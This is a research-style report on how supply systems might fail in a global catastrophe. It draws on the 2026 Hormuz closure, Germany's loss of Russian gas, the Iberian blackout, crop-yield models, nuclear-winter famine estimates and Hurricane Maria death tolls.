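- Make workplaces safer with more ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light, keep shifts apart, and train people to do one another's essential tasks.
- Offer safe housing on site, so that workers don't catch the disease at home or on the way to work.
- Reduce the risks that poorer workers face away from work, for example by banning water and electricity disconnections and arranging safe travel.
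- Plan how to provide water, food and communications if the normal systems fail anyway.

During COVID-19, some workers lived on site for a month at a time to keep water plants, the electricity grid and suppliers of protective equipment running. Such housing needs enough space to be useful, since migrant farm workers in crowded accommodation had more infections.

Henry and colleagues tested workplace measures in a simulated food factory with 103 employees. Intensive distancing and protection gave the best combination of fewer infections and lower costs. Frequent virus tests also worked well but were expensive, and vaccination that began only after an outbreak was too slow. The simulation can compare the measures, but it assumed that masks, face shields and air filters together would cut transmission at work by 80% and did not test whether they would. It also modelled only COVID-19, and an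 80% reduction could still leave R above 1 for a disease as contagious as measles.

### How many absences can a service survive?

Neither Gopal and colleagues nor Mulhall and colleagues give the most important number in this argument, the level of absence at which a power grid or water system would stop, and there seems to be no reliable general figure. During COVID-19, about a third of US water utilities had staff shortages that affected their work, but the country had no widespread loss of tap water. The threshold for most systems was therefore higher than the absence they experienced, but we can't tell from this whether it is 30%, 50% or 70%.

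There may not be a single threshold, because the effect depends on who is absent and for how long. A utility might manage without half of its office staff but not without the few people who know how to run a particular plant. Retired workers could fill some gaps, and neighbouring utilities could lend staff if they had any to spare. Operators can postpone inspections and repairs for weeks with no visible effect, until a pump breaks or a storm brings down a power line and too few people are available to fix it.

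The failure of one service can also cause another to fail. Mulhall and colleagues describe a cycle in which households that lose water and electricity suffer more infections, leaving fewer healthy workers to restore those services. This resembles the mutual dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled. But nobody has measured how strong the links are, so we can't calculate how close a country would be to a sudden collapse.

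Utilities could reduce the uncertainty by recording how many people each task needs and by running drills with fewer and fewer staff. Publishing the details for individual sites would be unwise, but governments could collect them confidentially to decide who should receive the first respirators.

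## What did the Hormuz closure and other recent disruptions show?

The results of cascading failure models depend heavily on how easily people can replace what they lose, and real disruptions are a way to check them. The largest energy disruption on record came in 2026, when war almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. Fighting also stopped most grain shipments across the Black Sea. The oil that Gulf producers failed to supply over eight months equaled about a ninth of what the world normally uses in that time, but the 2026 cereal harvest is still expected to be the second largest in history. Poorer countries suffered much of the harm.

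### Nine months at the strait

Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, according to Anews's (2026) summary of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran. Iran declared the strait closed to "hostile" ships, attacked merchant vessels and laid mines. According to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today*, the United States blockaded Iran in April, began escorting ships in May and agreed with Iran in June on 60 days of safe passage, but tensions soon rose again and the blockade resumed in July.

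Oil output rose and fell with the fighting. Producers who can't ship their oil soon run out of storage and have to shut their wells. At the worst point they had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IEA Sees Gradual Hormuz Recovery Tipping Into Significant 2027 Surplus* (2026). World supply jumped by 4.1 million barrels a day in June, when tankers began to move again, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2026). The recovery then stalled, and the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August put the Gulf output still shut in during July at 8.3 million barrels a day.

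The IEA estimated that by November the Gulf had failed to deliver 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of natural gas, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). The world normally uses that much oil in 27 days. The gas is roughly a tenth of a year's world trade in liquefied natural gas.

*Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports that crude oil exports recovered to 15 million barrels a day in October, 82% of the pre-war volume. Exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) were still at about half their pre-war volume, and European diesel cost 77% more than before the war. Supply chains run on diesel, so the crude export figure overstates the recovery for them.

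Ship traffic is harder to measure, and none of the following counts is complete. On 5 December, ship-tracking data showed about seven commercial vessels a day crossing the strait, 8% of normal, but many tankers sail with their transponders off (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*). In mid-November UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British naval office, estimated that traffic was about 65% below normal. Its estimate included crossings reported by the US military, which it couldn't verify. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) gives a lower count for 22–25 November, about 32 US-assisted crossings a day, compared with an average of 138 ships a day in 2025.

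The US military also says tankers under its protection have carried two billion barrels of crude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. If they did so between May and November, they averaged more than nine million barrels a day. The IEA counted only 7.6 million barrels a day of oil passing through the strait in August, so the American figure may be too high. Pipelines explain part of the gap between high Gulf exports and light traffic in the strait, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can pipe some of their crude to ports outside it, and those barrels count as Gulf exports too.

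The Strait of Hormuz is still dangerous to cross. Attackers struck 17 tankers there between 1 and 26 November. Iran said on 10 November that it would not reopen the strait until the United States met Iran's conditions.

### Where the missing oil came from

Oil prices rose less than many people had expected. The World Bank forecasts an average of $91 a barrel for 2026, up from $69 in 2025. In July Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, gave four reasons for the smaller rise in Semafor's *Energy will cost more in a ‘low-trust world’* (2026): large stocks from before the war, emergency reserves, the Saudi and Emirati pipelines, and higher output in other countries.

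Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026) and WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) report the IEA's November figures, which allow a rough estimate of how much each one contributed. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, and in October it averaged 2.9 million less, for a total shortfall of 1.8 billion barrels. Since the Gulf lost 2.8 billion, producers elsewhere must have added about a billion. The same method gives the other rows.

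| How the world covered 2.8 billion lost barrels | Million barrels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More oil from producers outside the Gulf | 1,000 | 36% |
| Lower use than a year earlier, April to October | 890 | 32% |
| Withdrawals from stocks | 460 | 16% |
| Oil that would have gone into storage at the 2025 rate | 320 | 11% |
| Unexplained | 130 | 5% |

The figures don't all cover the same dates or use the same baseline, so the shares could easily be off by several percentage points. Even so, stocks clearly offset less of the lost oil than new supply and lower use did. The table has no row for pipelines because oil that left by pipeline was never lost.

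Oil use fell most in May, when the world used 5.8 million barrels a day less than a year before, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast* (2026). Much of the drop came from things people can postpone. The products most affected were the raw materials for plastics, mainly LPG, ethane and naphtha. Airlines flew much less after the price of jet fuel nearly tripled, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May. But hundreds of millions of poor households also cook with LPG, and using less of it can mean going back to wood or charcoal.

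Oil stocks cushioned the disruption, but the world's observed stocks have fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began, and those on land are at their lowest since at least 2016. The IEA's members plan to make another 71 million barrels of emergency oil available by the end of February, which is less than a day of world use. The agency expects supply to exceed demand again in the last quarter of 2026, so rebuilding may already have begun. Until stocks are rebuilt, a second shock of the same size would do more harm than the first.

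### From blocked gas to dearer fertiliser

The closure blocked roughly a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade. The Gulf's main fertiliser is urea, which its factories make from cheap local gas. Published urea prices differ because they refer to different ports, grades and weeks. The World Bank's series tracks one product at Middle Eastern ports. Agrimaroc's *Prix de l'urée et du blé* (2026) compares that series with the Bank's price for American wheat.

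| Period | Urea, dollars per tonne | Tonnes of wheat that buy one tonne of urea |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 423 | 1.74 |
| April–June 2026 | 694 | 2.39 |
| July–September 2026 | 399 | 1.21 |
| October 2026 | 420 | 1.32 |

Urea cost 64% more in the spring than in 2025, then fell below its 2025 price within months, although the strait stayed largely closed. The World Bank attributes the fall to exports from China, which it expects to reach seven million tonnes in 2026, enough to replace much of the urea stuck in the Gulf. Prices of other fertilisers rose less but have stayed high, according to the World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026). In October, *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026), from IFDC, which promotes better use of fertiliser, described the markets as easing but still fragile.

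A price rise of this kind costs less grain than one might expect, because farmers give up the least useful fertiliser first. A farmer who wants the highest profit adds nitrogen until the last kilogram yields extra grain worth only what that kilogram cost. Urea is 46% nitrogen. At 2025 prices the last kilogram of nitrogen therefore had to yield

1.74 ÷ 0.46 = 3.8 kg of wheat

and at the prices of spring 2026

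2.39 ÷ 0.46 = 5.2 kg of wheat

Such a farmer lost between 3.8 and 5.2 kg of wheat for each kilogram of nitrogen saved. Averaged over all the nitrogen a farmer applies, each kilogram typically adds roughly 10 to 30 kg of grain, so the first cuts reduce the harvest far less than later cuts of the same size. The calculation leaves out transport and dealers' margins, and it fits well-fertilised fields in Europe much better than fields in sub-Saharan Africa, where many farmers use so little nitrogen that every kilogram matters.

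The timing of a fertiliser price rise matters as much as its size. FAO found that fertiliser was least affordable between April and June, compared with the price of wheat in the European Union, maize in Brazil, rice in southeast Asia and soybeans in the United States. By then many northern wheat farmers had bought and spread most of their nitrogen, but rice farmers who plant with the summer monsoon had not. World rice output is set to fall by 2.5%, which FAO attributes to farmers' lower profits and to El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall across the tropics.

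The effects of fertiliser and weather are hard to separate in any of this year's harvests. The American wheat crop fell by 23%, to its lowest in 55 years, but the World Bank attributes the fall to drought, extreme heat and a smaller planted area, according to Ámbito's *El Banco Mundial advierte sobre fuertes subas de hasta 28%* (2026).

Any clearer effect will come in 2027. FAO reported on 4 December that high fertiliser and fuel prices were discouraging farmers in most big wheat-growing countries from planting more. South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize, partly because of the expected weather. Prospects in Argentina and Brazil are good. If urea stays near its October price, as the World Bank expects, the loss from fertiliser alone should be modest.

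### Wheat that could not leave the Black Sea

Grain shipments from the Black Sea fell below half a million tonnes in September 2026, from 7.8 million a year earlier. The drop of about seven million tonnes equals roughly a sixth of the world's average monthly grain trade. The unshipped grain piled up in Russia and Ukraine, which is one reason world stocks are at a record. It also pushed down prices inside Russia, and a blocked port can reduce the next year's harvest this way because farmers have less reason to sow wheat.

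Importers were lucky in 2026. Turkey, Egypt and Morocco, which all buy a lot of foreign wheat, had good harvests of their own, according to Capital's *Küresel gıda fiyatları Kasım'da üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*. FAO expects Morocco to need 40% less imported wheat than usual. If North Africa had suffered a drought instead, the same blockade would have left more buyers competing for less grain.

World food production has held up well. MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026) reported that in late May FAO expected a cereal harvest of 2,982 million tonnes. By December the forecast had risen to 3,000 million, only 1.7% below the 2025 record. Fakti's *Global food prices fell by 1.2% in October* (2026) notes that this would be the second-largest harvest in history. In November, FAO's world food price index was 5.4% higher than a year earlier but 17.6%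 below its March 2022 peak, which came just after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The harvest is weaker evidence of resilience than it looks, because farmers in the north had sown their winter wheat months before the war began. The closure could affect only what they did to the crop after sowing.

### Who went without

When supply falls, prices rise until some buyers drop out, usually the poorest first. The market rationed oil this way in 2026. More than four billion people live in countries that got over 30% of their oil through Hormuz. Before the war, Asia took around 80% of the oil that passed through the strait and nearly 90% of the liquefied gas. The IEA says developing economies in Asia and Africa are particularly affected, and expects expensive fuel to slow the spread of electricity and clean cooking among households that already struggle to pay for energy.

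The world will spend $1.6 trillion on imported oil and gas in 2026, about $320 billion (a quarter) more than in 2025, while receiving less of both. By late October the World Bank had provided $8.7 billion in cheap loans and other aid to 25 countries hurt by the war, according to CNA's *World Bank sees commodity prices up 23% in 2026* (2026). That is less than 3% of the increase in spending, though rich importers will pay much of that increase themselves.

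In late 2025, before the war, the UN's World Food Programme estimated that 318 million people would face crisis levels of hunger or worse in 2026. At the least, they would have to skip meals or sell things they need to earn a living. In March it projected that the war could add almost 45 million people if it lasted past the middle of the year and oil stayed above $100 a barrel. The war did last that long, but oil has been above $100 for only part of the time, so the real increase may be smaller. Even the full 363 million would be about 4% of humanity, and most people at that level of hunger survive, so deaths would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

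The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) includes a scenario in which the Gulf war escalates, attacks on Black Sea grain ships continue, damage to Russia's oil industry persists and El Niño is very strong. Food prices in 2027 would then be 12% higher than the bank otherwise expects. The bank compares the result to the food crisis of the early 2010s, which pushed more than 40 million people into extreme poverty.

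### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans argued about what would happen if the gas stopped. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. A study by the consultancy Prognos for Bavarian industry estimated a loss of 12.7% of output in the second half of 2022, with 5.6 million jobs at risk. In March 2022 the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues expected a much smaller loss, between 0.5% and 3% of a year's output.

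The disagreement was mostly about substitution. For cases between an indispensable input and one that firms can replace freely, economists use a formula in which Y is output and E is gas, both as shares of their normal level:

Y = (a·E^r + 1 − a)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here a is the share of gas in all costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms shift away from gas when it becomes more expensive. At a σ of 0.1, a 10% rise in the relative price of gas cuts its use relative to other inputs by only about 1%. In the table, a is 1%, roughly the share in Germany.

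| Gas lost | Output lost with no substitution | Output lost if σ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% |

Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped those through the Nord Stream pipeline, the main route, at the end of August. *The power of substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) recounts that Germany used about a fifth less gas over the following winter and had no deep recession. The economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Households turned down their heating, factories burned oil instead of gas, and chemical firms made less ammonia and bought it abroad. Norway sent more gas by pipeline, and Germany opened its first floating terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, after about 200 days of work.

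This supported the economists who had expected substitution to work, but the test was easier than the sudden spring cutoff they had debated. The gas stopped in steps, which gave Germany time to fill its storage, and the winter was mild. Adjusting was still expensive. European gas briefly cost more than ten times its usual price, and the German government set aside up to €200 billion for relief. Other countries suffered too. When Pakistan tried to buy ten cargoes of liquefied gas in July 2022, no seller made an offer because Europe was paying more, and Pakistanis had long power cuts.

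### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds, leaving almost 60 million people without power. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high, and power stations disconnected to protect their equipment. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more stations to disconnect. Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed, and mobile networks gradually lost service over the afternoon as their batteries ran down.

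Engineers had to restart the grid in sections. They drew on hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power and on electricity from France and Morocco, then connected the sections that had power. Fully restoring the transmission network took about 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain.

News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. The causes included fumes from a home generator, a candle fire, and breathing equipment that stopped working. Such counts usually miss some deaths, such as those of frail people whose phones didn't work when they needed an ambulance. The true toll was probably higher, but still very small relative to the two countries' populations.

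Hospitals had fuel for their generators, many water systems hold about a day's supply, and the power came back before most of these reserves ran out. Multiplying the eight deaths by the number of half-days in a longer blackout would therefore not give a good estimate of its toll. In a two-week blackout, most of the deaths would come after the point at which this one ended.

### When everyone is short at once

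| Disruption | Size of the loss | Duration | Main help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf oil, 2026 | About 11% of world use | Over nine months so far | Producers in other regions |
| Russian gas to Germany, 2022 | Over half of supply, a fifth of use after replacement | Lasting | Norway and sellers of liquefied gas |
| Iberian electricity, 2025 | Nearly all | 12 to 16 hours | France and Morocco |

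In each case, the affected places could get supplies from places that were unaffected. Germany could buy ammonia because factories abroad were still making it, and Spain could draw power from France because the French grid had disconnected in time. If the same failure struck every region at once, there would be no unaffected suppliers. In the oil account above, other producers replaced more than a third of the lost Gulf supply. Without them, the world would have had to use even less oil or empty its stocks much faster. If half of the world's oil disappeared instead of a ninth, the emergency reserves that the IEA's members held in March 2026 could fill the gap for only about five weeks.

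Trouble in one market also tends to spread to others in a crisis. The World Bank finds that commodity prices influence one another more strongly in times of stress, and that they have done so since the Gulf war began. A country that plans to replace gas with coal, or wheat with rice, may have to compete for the substitute with other countries making the same switch.

Of the responses to these disruptions, using less would carry over best to a global failure, because it doesn't depend on a supplier elsewhere. In all these cases people first gave up the least important things, such as flights, plastics and the last kilogram of nitrogen, and they found more to give up than pessimists had expected. Forecasts of a global failure that treat every input as indispensable are therefore probably too pessimistic about the early stages. But the cuts that people have lived with for months were small,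 about 5% of the world's oil at the lowest point and a fifth of Germany's gas. Under the German formula, losing a fifth of the gas barely reduces a country's output, but losing four-fifths reduces it by two-thirds. The Iberian blackout was a cut that deep, but it was over by the next morning.

A very deadly pandemic would also remove many workers, which none of these disruptions did. Crews still sailed tankers through Hormuz under fire, and Spanish engineers were at work when the grid went down.

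## How many people would die if supply systems failed worldwide?

Supply systems have never failed everywhere at once, so researchers have to estimate the deaths through a chain of calculations. They work out which inputs farmers would lose, how far yields would fall, how much food would still cross borders, how many calories each person would have, and how many people would die. Each step needs an assumption, and an error at any step affects all the later ones.

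| Step | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|
| Lost inputs | How long stocks of fuel and fertiliser last, and whether farmers get them |
| Lost yield | Whether farms that use few inputs today show what other farms would grow without them |
| Lost trade | Whether countries with food to spare still sell and ship it |
| Calories per person | How much of the harvest still goes to animals, biofuel and waste |
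| Deaths | How people share the food that is left |

The scenario closest to a worldwide supply failure is global catastrophic infrastructure loss, the long-lasting failure of electricity and industry across continents or the whole world. An extreme solar storm, a nuclear war, coordinated cyberattacks or a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 could conceivably cause it.

### From lost inputs to lost harvests

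The most detailed yield estimates come from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across and compared each cell's yield with its climate, its soil and its use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Their statistical model is

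ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where μ is the expected yield, each x is an input or a feature of the climate or soil, and each β measures the effect of that x. Actual yields vary around μ according to a gamma distribution, which has no negative values and allows for a few very high ones.

The effects multiply because of the logarithm. For wheat, going from the highest nitrogen use in the data to the lowest cuts the expected yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39%. Doing both would leave 0.55 × 0.61 = 0.34, or about a third, of the expected yield.

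Moersdorf and colleagues then removed the inputs in two phases. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop but tractors run on stored diesel. Farmers have roughly a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticide, and less manure because they have slaughtered most of their animals for food. From the second year on, farmers have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticide, and get manure only from working cattle.

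| Crop | Yield lost in the first year | Yield lost from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because they get nitrogen from the air, but they depend heavily on machinery, so their yields drop when the diesel runs out.

Industrial farming regions lose the most because their yields depend more on inputs. Yields fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% from the second in North America and Oceania, and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. Africa loses about 26%, with little difference between the first year and later years. But African yields are often low already, and many African countries import grain from the regions that lose most.

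The first-year figures depend on how much diesel goes to farms. World stocks would run farm machinery for about 16 months if farms received all of them, and the team assumes that essential transport would use petrol instead. But most lorries run on diesel, and hospitals and water works would need it for their generators.

The estimate of second-year losses is probably too low. It is based on differences between farms today, and a farm that manages without a tractor today has draught animals, suitable seed and people who know the work. An industrial farm that suddenly lost its supplies would have none of these. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and there may not be enough traditional seed to replace it. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include seeds or skills, and expect most of the missing factors to make the losses worse. An earlier estimate, which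 assumed a return to pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60%.

The model also performs poorly for farms whose yields are already very low, and it implies that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which may reflect poor data. The general pattern, that losses are heaviest where farming is most industrial, is more reliable than the figure for any one crop or place.

### What importers would lose

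*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the second-year losses to 2022 records of trade between countries in these four crops. In its model, a country whose yields fall by 30% cuts all its exports by 30%, and no importer finds a new supplier. Most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports.

They compared this loss of infrastructure with a sudden loss of sunlight, using a simulated war between India and Pakistan that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The typical country's wheat yield falls by a similar amount in both scenarios, but after the loss of sunlight most countries lose 50–100% of their food imports. The resulting cold does the most damage at high latitudes, where the United States, Canada and Russia grow much of the wheat they export. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. Infrastructure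 loss affects exporters more equally because they all use industrial inputs, so trade shrinks more evenly.

The figures for infrastructure loss are best read as a minimum, because the model assumes that exporters would cut exports and domestic supply by the same percentage, which they probably would not do. Suppose a country normally grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 60 and exports 40, and its harvest falls by 40%. In the model, it exports 24 tonnes and keeps 36. A real government might well ban exports and keep all 60 tonnes, which would meet normal demand at home but leave its customers with none of its wheat.

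The model also leaves out transport. Without new fuel, many ships and lorries would stop, and grain could rot in port even if a country was willing to sell it. Jehn and colleagues think infrastructure loss could be the more disruptive of the two scenarios once such effects are included.

### From a 40% loss to calories per person

Suppose that farm output falls by 40% everywhere. In 2010 the world's food supply provided about 2,855 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day, 18% of it from animals and fish. If animals keep eating their usual share of the harvest, all foods shrink together:

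2,855 × 0.60 = 1,713 kcal

Households waste about a fifth of their food, so people would eat about 1,370 kcal.

Now suppose that people eat the animals' grain instead. About 34% of the three-billion-tonne cereal harvest normally goes to animals. After a 40% loss, that share would be 612 million tonnes, or 0.202 kg per person per day, which provides

0.202 × 3,500 = 707 kcal

Grazing animals would still supply some meat and milk. Pasture provides about 46% of what livestock eat, so the table includes 46% of the remaining food from animals.

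| Kcal per person per day | Normal | 40% loss, animals eat their usual share | 40% loss, people eat the feed grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant foods | 2,341 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Animal foods and fish | 514 | 308 | 142 |
| Grain taken from animals | 0 | 0 | 707 |
| Total supply | 2,855 | 1,713 | 2,254 |
| Eaten, if a fifth goes to waste | 2,284 | 1,370 | 1,803 |

One common method of converting calories into deaths sets a minimum, here 1,911 kcal per person a day, and assumes that as many people as possible get exactly that much and the rest get nothing. An average of 1,370 kcal would then support 72% of humanity. The next table gives the number of people left without food, out of 8.3 billion, and adds the 60% loss from the earlier estimate.

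| | 40% loss | 60% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Animals eat their usual share | 2.3 billion | 4.3 billion |
| People eat the feed grain | 0.5 billion | 3.1 billion |
| People eat the feed grain and halve their waste | None | 2.4 billion |

With a 40% loss, the same harvest could feed everyone or leave 2.3 billion people without food, depending on how carefully the grain is used. With a 60% loss, the number of people without food would far exceed 830 million, the death toll that defines a global catastrophe, even if the grain were used carefully.

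These numbers rest on simplified assumptions and are not forecasts. The calculation assumes that food reaches all its intended recipients, which is very optimistic, and that people doing farm work by hand need no extra calories. But it ignores stored grain. In the 1,370 kcal case, the 118 kg of cereals per person now in storage could cover each person's daily shortfall of 541 kcal for about 20 months if people shared it perfectly. The calculation also artificially divides people into those who eat enough and those who eat nothing. If everyone ate 1,370 kcal a day, most people would lose weight for months, and many would eventually die.

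### Famine after a nuclear war

The best-known estimates of deaths from global famine are for nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that famine could kill over two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and over five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Xia's team simulated the climate, crops and fisheries, then counted the people each country could not feed.

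| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The counts cover the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. They assume that all food trade stops, that half of the grain normally fed to animals goes to people, and that everyone who eats gets 1,911 kcal a day. As in the worked example, the result depends greatly on how people use the food. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing and shared equally across the world. Xia stresses in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global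 Famine* that the study simplifies many aspects of how the food system would respond. Another modelling team, Reisner and colleagues, expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the famine less severe.

The figure of five billion doesn't apply to a supply failure, because the two disasters damage farming in different ways. In the worst nuclear winter, crops produce about 90% fewer calories, since they can't grow in the cold and dark even with plenty of fertiliser. Without industry but with normal sunlight, the estimated losses are 35–60%, and almost all of today's farmland could still produce some food. But Xia's team assumes that farmers still have fuel and fertiliser and that each country can distribute its food, and a worldwide supply failure would remove all of these. A large nuclear war could do both kinds of damage at once, and Jehn and colleagues estimate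 that many countries would then lose 70–100% of their food imports.

### Would a year without power kill 90% of Americans?

A more extreme claim in American politics is that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of the population. It goes back at least to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics. According to the record of that hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the threat, whether this was realistic.

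Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experienced such a loss in a country of 300 million people, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million.

Later witnesses repeated the number. Pry (2014) told Congress that a severe solar storm or a nuclear EMP attack could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and societal collapse. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave two estimates, two-thirds or 90% dead within about a year, according to Power Magazine. The commission's 2017 testimony also included an estimate of up to 90%, Utility Dive reported. Nobody seems to have published a model that produces the figure.

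Graham's reasoning is weak even as a rough guide, because farming without modern industry can clearly support more than 30 million Americans. The United States had about 30 million people around 1860. By 1910 it had 92 million and still exported food, although hardly any of its farms had tractors or synthetic nitrogen. Those farms had more than 20 million horses and mules, and railways carried their crops, so modern Americans could not return to that way of farming overnight.

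American farms also grow far more than Americans eat. They harvest roughly 400 million tonnes of maize a year, most of which goes to animals, fuel and export. Half of that harvest would still provide more than 5,000 kcal per person per day. For 90% of Americans to die within a year, people in cities would have to starve because grain stayed on the farms, or dirty water and violence would have to kill enormous numbers of people. Some of this could happen in a year-long blackout. But without a model of how quickly transport, water and public order would fail and recover, there is no good reason to prefer an estimate of 90% to one of 30%, or to a much lower one.

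Experts also dispute whether such a blackout would happen. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, studied the effects of a high-altitude nuclear explosion on the grid for three years. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI found that a regional voltage collapse was possible, but found no support for a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years. Resilient Societies (2019), a group that campaigns for better grid protection, objected that 56 electric utilities had helped pay for the study and that EPRI itself called one of its main findings inconclusive. Both objections are fair, but they concern how long the power would be out and provide no evidence about how many people would die.

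### Three months without power in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria provides real data on a long blackout. It struck Puerto Rico, an American territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017. By the end of the year, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity and 68 days without running water.

After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths, but official counts miss many indirect deaths, so researchers estimated excess deaths instead. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. The government commissioned a separate study, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which accounted for how many people had left the island.

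| Estimate | Deaths | 95% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | 64 | None | To December 2017 |
| George Washington University | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 | September 2017 to February 2018 |
| Kishore and colleagues | 4,645 | 793–8,498 | 20 September to 31 December 2017 |

The survey's interval is so wide because only 38 people in the sampled households had died after the hurricane. The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, and correcting for this raised its estimate to 5,740. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a commentary arguing for a toll of about 1,100. Its objections are that so few deaths can't support an estimate for a whole island, and that the university publicised only the higher of its two scenarios. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, a 2025 study, also gives a lower figure than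 the university's. The university's estimate is probably the best guide, since it is compatible with the survey's and has a much narrower interval.

Relatives attributed about a third of all deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted medical care. In the survey, the death rate rose by 62%, so excess deaths made up 38% of all deaths (0.62 ÷ 1.62). Interrupted care could therefore account for most of the excess. This estimate rests on only about a dozen deaths, whose causes nobody verified, and some of these people might have died anyway. But other evidence also suggests that the blackout mainly killed people who were already vulnerable. The 2025 study found increases in deaths from heart disease, diabetes and sepsis, among other causes. George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018) reports that the risk rose everywhere for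 two months and stayed high longest among poor and elderly people.

Even the survey's central estimate is only about 0.14% of the population, far below 90%, but Puerto Rico had help that nobody would have in a global failure. Ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and generators, and about 280,000 people, roughly 8% of the population, left the island within five months. Maria's toll therefore reflects what happens when electricity and medical care fail but food still arrives. If food stopped arriving too, most of the deaths would probably have other causes, so Maria's toll, like that of the Iberian blackout, can't be scaled up to a global failure.

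### Could preparation reduce the toll?

Rationing would probably save the most lives at first, because it needs no new technology. In the worked example with a 40% loss, giving people the grain normally fed to animals reduces the number without food by 1.8 billion. Governments could also reserve diesel for tractors and food lorries. Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year as a chance to prepare for the second. During that year, people could build wagons and hand tools, set up communications that work without the grid, and teach farmers to rotate crops to control pests and keep soil fertile. Planting more soybeans and other legumes would partly make up for the missing fertiliser.

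Replanting matters even more after a loss of sunlight. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which hardy crops New Zealand could grow to feed itself in a nuclear winter without trade. Farmers would need to have the right seed before the disaster because they could not import it afterwards.

Other researchers study foods that people could make without normal farming, such as seaweed, sugar from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets made from foods like these for the worst nuclear winter. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) covers an even harsher case, in which the United States can't grow crops outdoors, catch fish or trade, and has to scale up other foods before its reserves run out.

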